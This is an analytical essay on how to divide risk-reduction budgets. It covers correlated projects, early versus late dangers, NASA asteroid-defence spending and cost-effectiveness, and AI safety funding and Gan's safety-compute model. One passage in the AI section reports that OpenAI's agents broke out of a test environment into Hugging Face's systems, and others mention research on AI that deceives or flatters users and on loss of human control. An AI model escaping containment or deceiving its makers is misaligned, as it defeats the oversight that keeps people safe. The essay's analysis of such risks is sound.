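Many agencies score their projects, rank them and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Unlike "worst first" budgeting, this method can account for how much good each project does per dollar. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that it can still fail when the projects' benefits are uncertain and correlated, as they often are.

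Suppose a pandemic would kill 1,000 people unless at least one vaccine works, and a government can afford to develop two of three candidates. Vaccines A and B each have a 60% chance of working, but they rely on the same method, so either both work or both fail. Vaccine C uses an unrelated method and has a 50% chance. If the government ranks the vaccines by their chance of working, it funds A and B, which gives a 60% chance of a working vaccine and prevents 600 expected deaths. Funding A and C gives an 80% chance, since both fail only 20% of the time, and prevents 800 expected deaths. Despite ranking last, C adds more than B because it may work when A fails.

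The government could correct this list by ranking the remaining projects again after choosing A, when B would add nothing and C would add 20 percentage points. But choosing one project at a time can still miss the best combination, as Martin and Pindyck's example of three disasters shows.

Correlation matters less when benefits add up. If A, B and C were vaccines for three different diseases, each of which would kill 1,000 people, funding A and B would prevent 1,200 expected deaths and funding A and C would prevent 1,100, whether or not A and B succeeded or failed together. A government that cared only about expected deaths should then follow the list. One that especially wanted to avoid saving nobody might still choose A and C, because the chance of both failing would be 20%, compared with 40% for A and B. Whether the list is wrong for that government depends on how much importance it puts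 on avoiding that outcome.

Cox's remedy is to compare whole portfolios of projects, as investors do. He thinks the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards and computer security generally give worse recommendations because they don't do this. A computer can quickly check every possible combination of projects, of which there are 128 for seven projects and about 17 million for 24. Finding out which projects would fail together is much harder. A funder can begin by asking what each project assumes. Ten research grants that all rely on the same theory of how AI might become dangerous offer less protection than a funder would expect from their separate scores.

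### Dangers that might come soon

Funders also have to decide when to work on each danger. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, funders should favour dangers that might come early, because less work will have been done on them by the time they arrive.

He compares two kinds of AI safety work. One is useful if AI with roughly human-level general ability arrives within 20 years, and the other if it arrives in the 50 years after that. Since nobody knows how hard either problem is, he assumes logarithmic returns. The chance that an extra unit of work solves a problem is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will have done on it before they need the solution. The value of early-scenario work divided by the value of late-scenario work is

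(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

S stands for soon, L stands for later, p is the probability of having to face the problem, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Researchers can foresee the needs of the next 20 years better than those of the following 50, which tends to favour the early scenario.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though they judged the early scenario less than a quarter as likely.

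In his second model, work done today attracts more people to the field, so adding 1% to the total now keeps it 1% higher until the solution is needed. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario, since adding 1% to a smaller field takes less work. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. This makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

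Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people may have been neglecting the early scenario. The estimates vary too widely to support a much stronger conclusion. Combining the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy uses a flatter power curve for health programmes, with n of 0.375, on which ten times as much work reduces the marginal return by a factor of only 2.4. With that curve, the first model gives a ratio of 0.78, which slightly favours the later scenario.

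The estimates are also more than a decade old. Forecasters have since underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the early scenario a higher probability than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues did. If the two scenarios were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour early work. But people have done much more work on near-term AI since 2015, which would lower both figures.

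Cotton-Barratt suspects that people avoid preparing for early dangers partly because they don't want to look foolish. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for a danger with a 1% chance of coming soon will probably look foolish afterwards. Such work can also weaken the case for preparing for later dangers if its supporters sound too certain and nothing happens. Neither problem makes the work less valuable if the danger does come, but the second is a reason to state the odds plainly.

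### Dividing a budget between an early danger and a steady one

Work on the later problem in these models can wait, because nobody will need the solution for decades. But postponing protection against a steady risk leaves people exposed in the meantime. A large asteroid, for example, is as likely to hit this year as in any other.

Suppose a government has $10 million a year for 50 years to spend on two dangers. The first might happen once, ten years from now, and has an expected loss of 100 deaths. The second has an expected loss of 500 deaths. Assume also that returns are logarithmic and both dangers are equally tractable. If timing didn't matter, the government would divide the money in proportion to risk and give the early danger a sixth.

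If the second danger can strike only at the end of the 50 years, that is still the right division of the whole $500 million, and it gives the early danger $83 million. But all of that must come from the first ten years' money, so the early danger should get 83% of the budget for a decade and nothing afterwards. A government that applied the proportional rule to each year's budget separately would have spent only $17 million on the early danger by the time it arrived.

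Now suppose the second danger is steady, with an expected loss of ten deaths in each of the 50 years. Money spent on it in the first decade saves people in that decade and continues to protect them later. If we treat the last 40 years as a single period, the best amount for the early danger, y, in millions of dollars, satisfies

100 / y = 100 / (100 − y) + 400 / (500 − y)

The left side is proportional to the return on another dollar spent on the early danger, and the right side to the return on another dollar spent on the steady one, with one term for the first decade and another for the remaining 40 years. The solution is to spend about $40 million on the early danger, or 40% of the first decade's budget. That is still more than twice its proportional share of a sixth, but only half as much as it got when the steady danger could wait.

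The proportional rule doesn't specify the period over which to add up losses, and this choice can greatly change the budget. In this example, the early danger accounts for a sixth of the expected deaths over 50 years and half of those in the first ten, and its best share of the first decade's budget lies between those two fractions. Jones's 1% risk from AI is about 700 times the asteroid risk over a decade. Over a century, the asteroid risk is ten times as large, but a one-time risk from AI is still 1%, so the ratio falls to about 70.

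A government might still hold back some of the money for the early danger if it expected to learn much more about that danger before the deadline, or if researchers couldn't use it well that quickly. Training new researchers takes a long time to produce results, so Cotton-Barratt thinks it suits late dangers better and that early ones call for direct work on the problem.

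## Asteroids: what the money bought and what is left to buy

Asteroid defence is a good test of these ideas because astronomers kept estimating the risk while governments paid to reduce it. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that NASA spent $3.7 million on finding near-Earth asteroids in 2009. By 2024 NASA was spending $296.7 million on planetary defence, about 80 times as much. The National Research Council estimated in 2010 that the residual hazard had already fallen from about 1,000 expected deaths a year to 91. Nearly all the growth in spending therefore came after astronomers had dealt with most of the risk.

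Dreier thinks politics explains the growth better than any new argument about the danger. The White House proposed its first large increase, for 2011, when it was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid. It proposed doubling the budget for 2014 when NASA wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. Congress began paying for a test of asteroid deflection before NASA had formally proposed one, probably because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new planetary mission.

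Most of the money now goes to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's science budget by 46% but keep the telescope, which Dreier expects to launch within two years (2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

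NASA expected in 2025 that planetary defence would cost $346 million in 2027 and $81 million in 2028, once the telescope was in space. The figure of about $300 million a year is therefore near a peak. If 2025 cost the same as 2024, the average from 2024 to 2030 is about $212 million a year.

Europe's main contribution is Hera, a spacecraft inspecting the asteroid NASA used for its deflection test. Chevalier puts its cost at about $398 million over several years. Her generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year, about half as much per person as in the United States.

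### Why the first surveys did so much

*Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan 2022), written for the research group CEARCH, combines several older studies to estimate how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth and how many people they would kill. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss before any surveys.

| Diameter | Chance of an impact each year | Deaths per impact | Expected deaths a year |
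|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 300 metres | 1 in 200 | 145,000 | 725 |
| 300 metres to 1.5 km | 1 in 25,000 | 2.06 million | 82 |
| Over 1.5 km | 1 in 500,000 | 3.4 billion | 6,800 |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 100 million | 6.3 billion | 63 |

Tan's total of 7,670 expected deaths a year is several times Clark Chapman's 1,000, but in both estimates the largest asteroids account for about nine-tenths of the hazard. On Tan's figures, finding 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across has removed about 6,500 of the expected deaths. These large asteroids still account for about 340 deaths a year and smaller ones for up to 800, so most of the remaining danger comes from asteroids that could destroy a city or a region.

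Astronomers have found a much lower share of these. In October 2022 they knew of about 40% of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres, and Tan says they were finding another 500 or so a year. At that rate the share is now nearly half. For asteroids of 100 to 300 metres it is about 30%, according to a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*. More than a million objects may be at least as large as the roughly 60-metre one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, so astronomers have found at most about 4% of those that are Tunguska-sized or larger.

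The early surveys were also very cheap. If they cost $5 million a year for the 15 years to 2010, which is more than NASA spent in either 2008 or 2009, then each $1 million removed about 12 expected deaths a year, based on the National Research Council's figures. NEO Surveyor will cost about $1.2 billion from 2024 to 2030. Even if it removed all 91 expected deaths a year that remained in 2010, each $1 million would remove less than a tenth of an expected death a year, about 160 times less than the early surveys.

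Allowing for the roughly $700 million that NASA spent or planned to spend on observations between 2011 and 2023, logarithmic returns would explain a fall by a factor of about 75. Returns have fallen faster than that because the most dangerous asteroids were also the easiest to see. *Открытия больших астероидов практически прекратились* (Jin, 2026) reports that, according to researchers at a Russian institute, discoveries of large asteroids have practically stopped. But returns started so high that even a steep fall doesn't show that the next telescope is a bad investment.

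### What DART showed

Finding an asteroid on a collision course is of limited use if nobody can move it. NASA tested one method in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres across that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes. The mission cost about $314 million, according to Dreier's budget figures, some of which are projections from 2019.

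Hera reached Dimorphos in November 2026. According to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, its first images show that the collision flattened one face of the asteroid and left a crater across its whole width, while other areas looked unchanged. These details help engineers predict how another asteroid would respond to a similar collision.

The test is less reassuring about asteroids that could end civilisation, because one ten times as wide as Dimorphos would have about 1,000 times the mass, and the same collision would change its speed by only a thousandth as much. Tan reports that a nuclear explosion could deliver 10 to 100 times as much momentum as a collision for the same launch weight. Either method works better with years of warning, because a small change in speed then has longer to carry the asteroid off course.

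Surveys and deflection make each other more valuable. Suppose astronomers have a 45% chance of finding a dangerous asteroid in time, and a deflection mission would then have an 80% chance of working. The chance of preventing the impact is 36%. If better surveys doubled the chance of finding the asteroid, they would double the value of having tested deflection. Money spent on either would achieve nothing if the other were impossible.

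### A 3% chance that disappeared

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was large enough to destroy a city. In February 2025, astronomers' estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 peaked at 3%. Later that month, they announced that it was no longer a threat.

Estimates often rise and then fall sharply like this. The first few observations of an asteroid fit many possible orbits, so on the date of the possible impact it could be anywhere in a wide region of space. If that region is 100 times as wide as the Earth and the Earth is somewhere inside it, the chance of a collision is about 1%. More observations might shrink the region to 33 Earth widths, which raises the chance to 3% if the Earth is still inside. If the next observations show that the Earth is outside the region, the chance falls almost to zero.

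Tan's average for an impact of this kind is 145,000 deaths, so a 3% chance meant 4,350 expected deaths, many times the hazard from all undiscovered asteroids in a typical year. A budget proportional to the latest estimate would have moved most of the planetary defence money to one asteroid and back within weeks. At $14.2 million a death, another DART would have been worth launching if governments had had to decide then. But Tan allows about five years to prepare a mission, so they had time to wait for more observations, which cost far less than a spacecraft.

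Radar can settle such questions especially well. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that observations in March 2021 ruled out the last remaining possible impacts by the asteroid Apophis, including one in 2068. The observations also helped reduce the uncertainty in its position during a close approach in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few.

### What the next telescope adds

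In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020, but didn't fund the work. NASA officials predicted that NEO Surveyor would let them reach that target 15 years sooner than conventional ground-based telescopes. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, the telescope is worth its $1.2 billion if it prevents about 85 expected deaths. That is about six a year worldwide over the 15 years gained, which seems plausible when the whole remaining hazard was 91 expected deaths a year.

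But the head start depends on which other telescopes are working. Tan estimates that existing telescopes find about 2% of the objects larger than 140 metres each year, that the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile could add 6.2%, and that NEO Surveyor could add 6.7%. Raising the share found from 48% to 90% would take 21 years with the existing telescopes alone and about five if NEO Surveyor joined them, a saving close to NASA's figure of 15 years. With the Rubin Observatory also working, NEO Surveyor shortens the search only from about five years to three. To be worth its full cost, it would then have to prevent about 37 deaths a year during a head start of just over two years.

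These constant rates are too optimistic, because the last asteroids will be the hardest to find, so the true head start is probably longer. NASA has also spent most of the money already. Its 2025 projections put the telescope's remaining cost at only about $409 million from 2027 to 2030. Even with the shorter head start, finishing the telescope is worthwhile if it prevents about 13 deaths a year. Before NASA started building it, the telescope would have had to prevent many more deaths a year to be worthwhile.

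### The case for a standby rocket

Tan's own cost-effectiveness estimate is for lobbying the US government to keep a rocket ready for asteroids that astronomers discover late. He gives the lobbying a 54% chance of success, astronomers a 59% chance of detecting the asteroid in time, and the rocket a 98% chance of working. On these figures, the lobbying would cut the remaining risk by about a third. He concludes that spending $100,000 on it would avert 1,352 DALYs (years of healthy life lost to death and disability), making it about twice as cost-effective as giving to one of GiveWell's top charities.

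This surprised Tan, who had expected asteroid defence to do badly. The result depends heavily on how he counts the cost. He counts $21.7 million for the lobbying but only $593,000 for the rocket, because the lobbying might fail and because he thinks most government money would otherwise do far less good than a charity's. This method may suit a donor deciding whether to pay lobbyists, but a government has to count the rocket's full price. If the rocket cost $1 billion, the expected cost would be about 25 times Tan's figure.

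He also overestimates the remaining risk. Because astronomers had found 40% of the objects larger than 140 metres, he assumes that NASA had dealt with about 39% of the harm from asteroids of every size. But astronomers had found about 95% of the largest asteroids, which account for most of the harm in his model. Correcting this cuts the benefit by about four fifths, so even the lobbying would be only about 0.4 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity.

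### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, thinks planetary defence neglects the impacts that matter most. An object about 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, could end civilisation or wipe out humanity. Astronomers might not see a comet of that size from the outer solar system until it was about as far from the Sun as Jupiter, when it could be less than a year from hitting Earth. Only nuclear explosives could stop it, and building and testing a spacecraft to deliver them would take far longer than a year, so Marks wants countries to have nuclear devices ready to launch.

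He points out that surveys of near-Earth asteroids can't give years of warning about a comet that has never come near the Earth. This is a good reply to the view that the surveys have "virtually eliminated" the risk of a global catastrophe. Comet impacts may be about 100 times rarer than asteroid impacts, but a comet can carry more than 100 times as much energy.

Marks goes too far when he treats not knowing the date of the next impact as more important than its low probability. A chance of 1 in 100 million a year already accounts for the possibility that the next impact comes this year. He also cites a calculation by Jason Matheny, who supposed that a $20 billion defence system would reduce a one in a million chance of extinction over the next century. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, a perfect system would save 10 million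 expected years of life, at $2,000 each. Marks reports $4,000, which is consistent with a system that works half the time. US health programmes commonly value a year of life at $100,000.

Nearly all of those years would be lived by people who haven't been born yet. If we count only the 10 billion people alive, such a system would prevent 5,000 expected deaths at $4 million each, which still passes the government's test. If the United States paid for it alone and counted only Americans, it would prevent 170 expected deaths at almost $120 million each. Marks suggests that even $1 trillion would be worth paying, but at that price the system would cost $200,000 per year of life, even if we include 1,000 years of future generations.

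A standby nuclear arsenal might also be dangerous. It removes at most a one in a million chance of extinction per century, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of extinction through nuclear war by more than that. Marks answers that waiting for a safer technology may be pointless, because any technology able to deflect a large object could be misused, but that isn't a reason to build the dangerous version. Tan ignores the problem because countries with nuclear missiles would gain little from asteroid weapons, but he is considering a single rocket, not an arsenal. Neither author estimates the added risk.

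### The price of an American life

Chevalier uses spending on asteroids to infer how much the United States is willing to pay to prevent an extinction. She adds the chance of an impact that could end civilisation, which is 1 in 700,000 a year, to the chance that a smaller asteroid hits the United States. Smaller impacts that could kill large numbers of people happen about once in 20,000 years, and the country covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so the second chance is about 1 in a million a year. The total risk is 2.4 in a million a year.

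She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of dying from an asteroid impact by 12 in a million. Among 340 million people, it prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark, and about a nineteenth of the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. If preventing another death would cost that little, the government should spend more.

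Chevalier wrongly counts the smaller impacts as if each would kill every American. An asteroid that destroyed a city of a million people would kill about 0.3% of Americans, so these impacts would add little to the total if counted correctly. With the larger impacts alone, the cost per death prevented is about $1.2 million. The next table shows what one further change at a time does to that figure.

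| Calculation | Cost per American death prevented |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's original | $0.75 million |
| Larger impacts only | $1.2 million |
| An impact kills 43% of Americans instead of all | $2.9 million |
| Cost at the margin, with logarithmic returns | $9.9 million |
| NASA removed 5% of the original risk instead of half | $12 million |
| Benefits last 50 years instead of ten | $0.25 million |

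The 43% matches Tan's estimate of 3.4 billion deaths worldwide. Chevalier's $0.75 million is an average over all the spending. She assumes constant returns but acknowledges they may be worse. If returns are logarithmic, the last dollar of the $3 billion does about an eighth as much good as the average dollar.

The halving is the most doubtful step. Chevalier counts spending since 2015, but astronomers had found most of the large asteroids by then. If the share found rose only from 90% to 95%, the spending removed a twentieth of the original risk, and the cost per death prevented is close to the official value. However, this leaves out any protection from smaller asteroids, which was the main purpose of the money, and NEO Surveyor has not yet launched.

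Counting only ten years of benefits has the opposite effect. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, tracking it costs little, and a tested deflection method remains available. If NASA removed only 5% of the original risk but the benefits last 50 years, the cost falls from $12 million to about $2.5 million per American death prevented, or about $0.1 million per death prevented if everyone in the world counts equally.

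Asteroid defence may therefore be underfunded by the government's own standards, although the figure of $0.75 million a life is weak evidence of this. This makes its budget a doubtful guide to spending on AI. Multiplying a $300 million asteroid budget by 700 gave AI $210 billion a year, but the method also multiplies any shortfall in the asteroid budget by 700. In 2028, when NASA expects to spend $81 million, the same method would give AI $57 billion, even if neither risk had changed.

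### Why countries might spend too little

One of Chevalier's explanations for low spending is that people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. She notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad at all. But different values could lead to the same budgets, so we can't infer from low spending that the public holds this view.

If the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, as she also suggests, it may put little pressure on politicians. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, though, 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. The question didn't mention cost, which makes support easier to express, and the answers don't show whether people would prefer to spend $300 million a year or $3 billion.

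Countries can also free-ride, leaving others to pay for the work. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that cared only about them would ignore 96% of the lives saved. By that standard, even with a 15-year head start, NEO Surveyor would have to prevent about 140 deaths a year worldwide to be worth its full cost, which is more than the whole residual hazard in 2010. The United States is building the telescope anyway, perhaps because it values foreign lives or because politicians want the science and the jobs. Free-riding can explain why the world spends too little, but it doesn't explain everything the United States does.

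In 2025 Chevalier wrote that countries outside the United States and Europe were not spending meaningfully, but China is now building an early warning system with telescopes on the ground and satellites in orbit (Lin, 2026, *China is building early warning system to spot Earth-smashing asteroids*). Countries also cooperate, as when NASA chose American scientists to join Hera, the mission Europe designed to study the results of DART.

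Countries could find it harder to agree on deflecting an asteroid than on searching for one. Marks imagines the United States pushing an asteroid away from its own territory. As the asteroid's path shifts, the predicted impact point crosses Moscow before moving off the Earth. If the mission failed halfway, Russia would suffer for an attempt to protect Americans, so it might threaten retaliation before the launch.

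Chevalier expects free-riding to be a bigger problem with AI than with asteroids. A country that contributes nothing to asteroid defence doesn't make an impact more likely. But if the United States restrained its AI companies to reduce the risk, other countries might develop AI faster to gain the economic benefits, and so undo some of the reduction.

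## AI: what more money would buy, and whether the gap is a mistake

Asteroid budgets are a poor guide to how much to spend on AI safety, so the case for spending more has to rest on what the money would do. Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. They now give more than a hundred times as much, so we can ask what the earlier money achieved and what stops funders from spending the rest well.

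### Spending in 2026

The funder Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety up to 2024. It gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. If its share is still that large, all donors together will give between $1 billion and $2 billion that year.

Some published totals look larger because they cover several years. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors for work on existential risk from AI. Her October 2026 total, published as "Nearly $3 Billion", combines money already given with money that funders are expected to give, so it isn't a yearly budget either. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

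Companies' safety spending is harder to determine. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects figures from Anthropic's documents. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic estimated, from rough labels covering a single week, that safety took about 6% of its research compute. If research uses between half and 73% of the company's compute, that 6% costs $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. OpenAI and Google might each spend as much on safety, which would bring the total for the three companies to $3 billion, but that is a guess.

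A rough range for 2026 is therefore $2 billion to $5 billion, counting charitable grants for AI safety and leading companies' safety compute, but not government budgets or the companies' salaries. The United States and Britain both have AI safety institutes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the institutes have struggled to keep staff. Even $500 million a year for such institutes would be small compared with the uncertainty about how much the companies spend.

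This range is 7 to 17 times the roughly $300 million NASA spends on asteroids. It is also 20 to 50 times the $100 million that *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* cites as AI safety spending in 2025, although that figure may count fewer kinds of spending. With this range, the letter's 8,000 to 1 ratio of military to AI safety spending would now be between 160 and 400 to 1.

### What the money has bought

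In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent six days at OpenAI. TNW considers this the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading company's worst incident. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 for research on controlling AI systems that might deceive their makers, and the people it supported were available when a company needed outsiders who understood the problem. The incident doesn't show how much they reduced the risk.

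Progress on some safety problems can be measured. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For work like this, a funder can buy compute instead of searching for scarce people, so returns may fall slowly as spending rises, as they do for bed nets. But the agents needed failures that somebody had already defined and could score, and the most dangerous failures of future systems may not be among them.

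Research agents also need someone to judge which research is worth doing. In the TASTE study, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. More money for automated research could therefore produce many more proposals than people have time to assess.

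Experts also disagree about how much good past spending did. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and grants reward unambitious research. A commenter called Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, was "probably pretty bad" for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful. If Buck is right, the average return on a large part of past spending was poor. But his argument is more about which projects to fund than about whether funding helps.

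The value of the next grant also depends on how much has already been spent. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarises more than 25 conversations with people in the field in early 2024. Donors then had less money and many more projects to fund than a few years earlier, so the next grant looked more valuable. By the same reasoning, it should look less valuable now that the largest funder has more than doubled its giving in a year, unless the number of good projects has grown just as fast.

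### What limits good spending

Funders mostly say they are short of people. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

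Good applications are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes many critical gaps for which Coefficient Giving has received no good applications. To fill them, its staff must work out what is needed and find someone to do it, which takes far more of their time per dollar than reading proposals. The funder closed one of its open calls to free up that time. In *Project Tailwind*, it now asks founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

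Another $1 million given to a funder in this position may achieve little this year, but paying for the missing staff could achieve a lot. If a grantmaker costs $500,000 a year to employ and directs $30 million in grants, that cost is less than 2% of the grants. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* argues that new specialists would also open up neglected research areas containing some excellent grants, not only mediocre ones. Returns in each new area would then start high before declining, so the field's returns would fall more slowly than they do within the areas funders already know.

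These accounts come from people trying to recruit grantmakers, who have a reason to stress the shortage. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Still, an organisation that had run out of good projects would have little use for more staff to look for them. The shortage may ease as the field trains more people.

Nobody knows how long the money will last. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once both companies have gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five people who know the field what would happen if the value of the AI companies fell by 80% within two years. One cited a 10% estimate of the chance from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the largest existing donors also hold much of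 their wealth in AI.

TNW raises the concern that a crash would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when the case for scrutiny became stronger. One of Chen's commenters suggests that the loss might not matter, because the money would be worth much less after a crash. The commenter is right if a crash slows AI down and postpones the danger. But if governments or cheaper developers carried on, the danger would remain, with less money for scrutiny. A funder can guard against this by paying for training and long projects while the money is available.

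### Gan's model of safety compute

None of this evidence shows what share of the risk more money would remove, but Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates it from a set of assumptions. In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and that one company uses 50% of its compute to improve its models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

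In each month, the chance of catastrophe is approximately

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having AI of a given ability for a month, k is the danger of each step up in ability, and pace is how fast ability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves all the danger that comes later. If s is the share of compute spent on safety, each month adds to S by

σ × [½ + ½ √(s / 5%)]

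At safety's usual share, half of the learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models in use. The other half is proportional to the square root of s, so quadrupling safety's share doubles it. The productivity of safety research, σ, is 0.086 a month. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

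Gan takes the starting probability of 75% from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The extra safety compute comes from customers, who give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If safety's share of compute is constant, the extra compute raises that share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the probability to 58%. If the share starts above a third and falls back to 5% by the halfway point in ability, the probability is 51%. Shifting safety work earlier helps because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger, and because customers lose less when the company has less compute and its models are worse.

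The same policy lowers a starting probability of 25% to 14%, 10% to 5.3%, and 5% to 2.6%. In every case it removes just under half of the cumulative hazard, which is a result of Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured σ, so Gan chose the value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a stricter safety regime, which Gan treats as equivalent to such a pause. For the 25% case, Gan assumed that the pause would cut the hazard in the same proportion, so anyone who rejects the AI Futures Project's judgment has no reason to accept either the 51% or the 14%.

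The equations can still be used to estimate the effect of doubling safety's share. If it rises from 5% to 10% throughout, the cumulative hazard falls by about 24%, or by about 3% if safety research is only a tenth as productive.

Two other assumptions make the results optimistic. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. When Gan lets the danger continue, a constant-share policy that costs customers the same 11.5% leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that safety research needs only compute, whereas the people who fund it say they are short of skilled people and good ideas.

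### The break-even test

A division of money between AI and asteroids can be right even if it isn't proportional to risk, provided AI is harder to deal with by enough to make up the difference. Setting the marginal return on a logarithmic curve, R t / x, equal for AI and asteroids gives

t_asteroids / t_AI = (R_AI / R_asteroids) ÷ (x_AI / x_asteroids)

The left side is the tractability gap. It has to equal the ratio of the risks divided by the ratio of the budgets.

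Jones's figure for AI risk, 1% over a decade, is about 700 times the risk of a civilisation-threatening asteroid. Equal budgets for AI and asteroids would be right only if doubling asteroid spending removed 700 times as large a share of asteroid risk as doubling AI spending removed of AI risk. AI spending is currently 7 to 17 times asteroid spending, so the current division is right only if the share is 42 to 105 times as large. A budget proportional to risk would give AI $210 billion, which is also 42 to 105 times what it gets now.

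The answer depends heavily on the size of the AI risk, so the table also uses the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The chance of a civilisation-threatening impact by 2100 is about 1 in 9,500.

| Estimate of the AI risk | AI risk as a multiple of asteroid risk | Tractability gap that would justify current spending | Share of the AI risk that a doubling would remove at break-even |
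|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% by 2100 | 11 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 3% to 7% |
| Jones, 1% over a decade | 700 | 42 to 105 | 0.05% to 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 20% by 2100 | 1,900 | 110 to 280 | 0.02% to 0.04% |

The last column shows the share of AI risk that doubling AI spending would have to remove to do as much good as doubling asteroid spending. Astronomers have already found about 95% of the largest asteroids, so doubling asteroid spending could remove at most the last 5% of the original risk. Dividing that 5% by the gap gives the share for AI.

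For anyone who accepts a 1% risk per decade, this test is very easy to meet. Gan's equations imply that doubling spending would remove 24% of the risk, or 3% with much weaker research. Jones's rough value for effectiveness, 0.01, implies about 0.7%. None of these figures is a measurement, but the test can be met without much confidence in any of them. Someone who sees a 90% chance that more money would do nothing, and a 10% chance that doubling it would remove 5% of the risk, should expect doubling to remove 0.5%, which is at least four times what the test requires. At a 1% risk, the gap between proportional and actual spending on AI is therefore much larger than plausible differences in tractability can justify.

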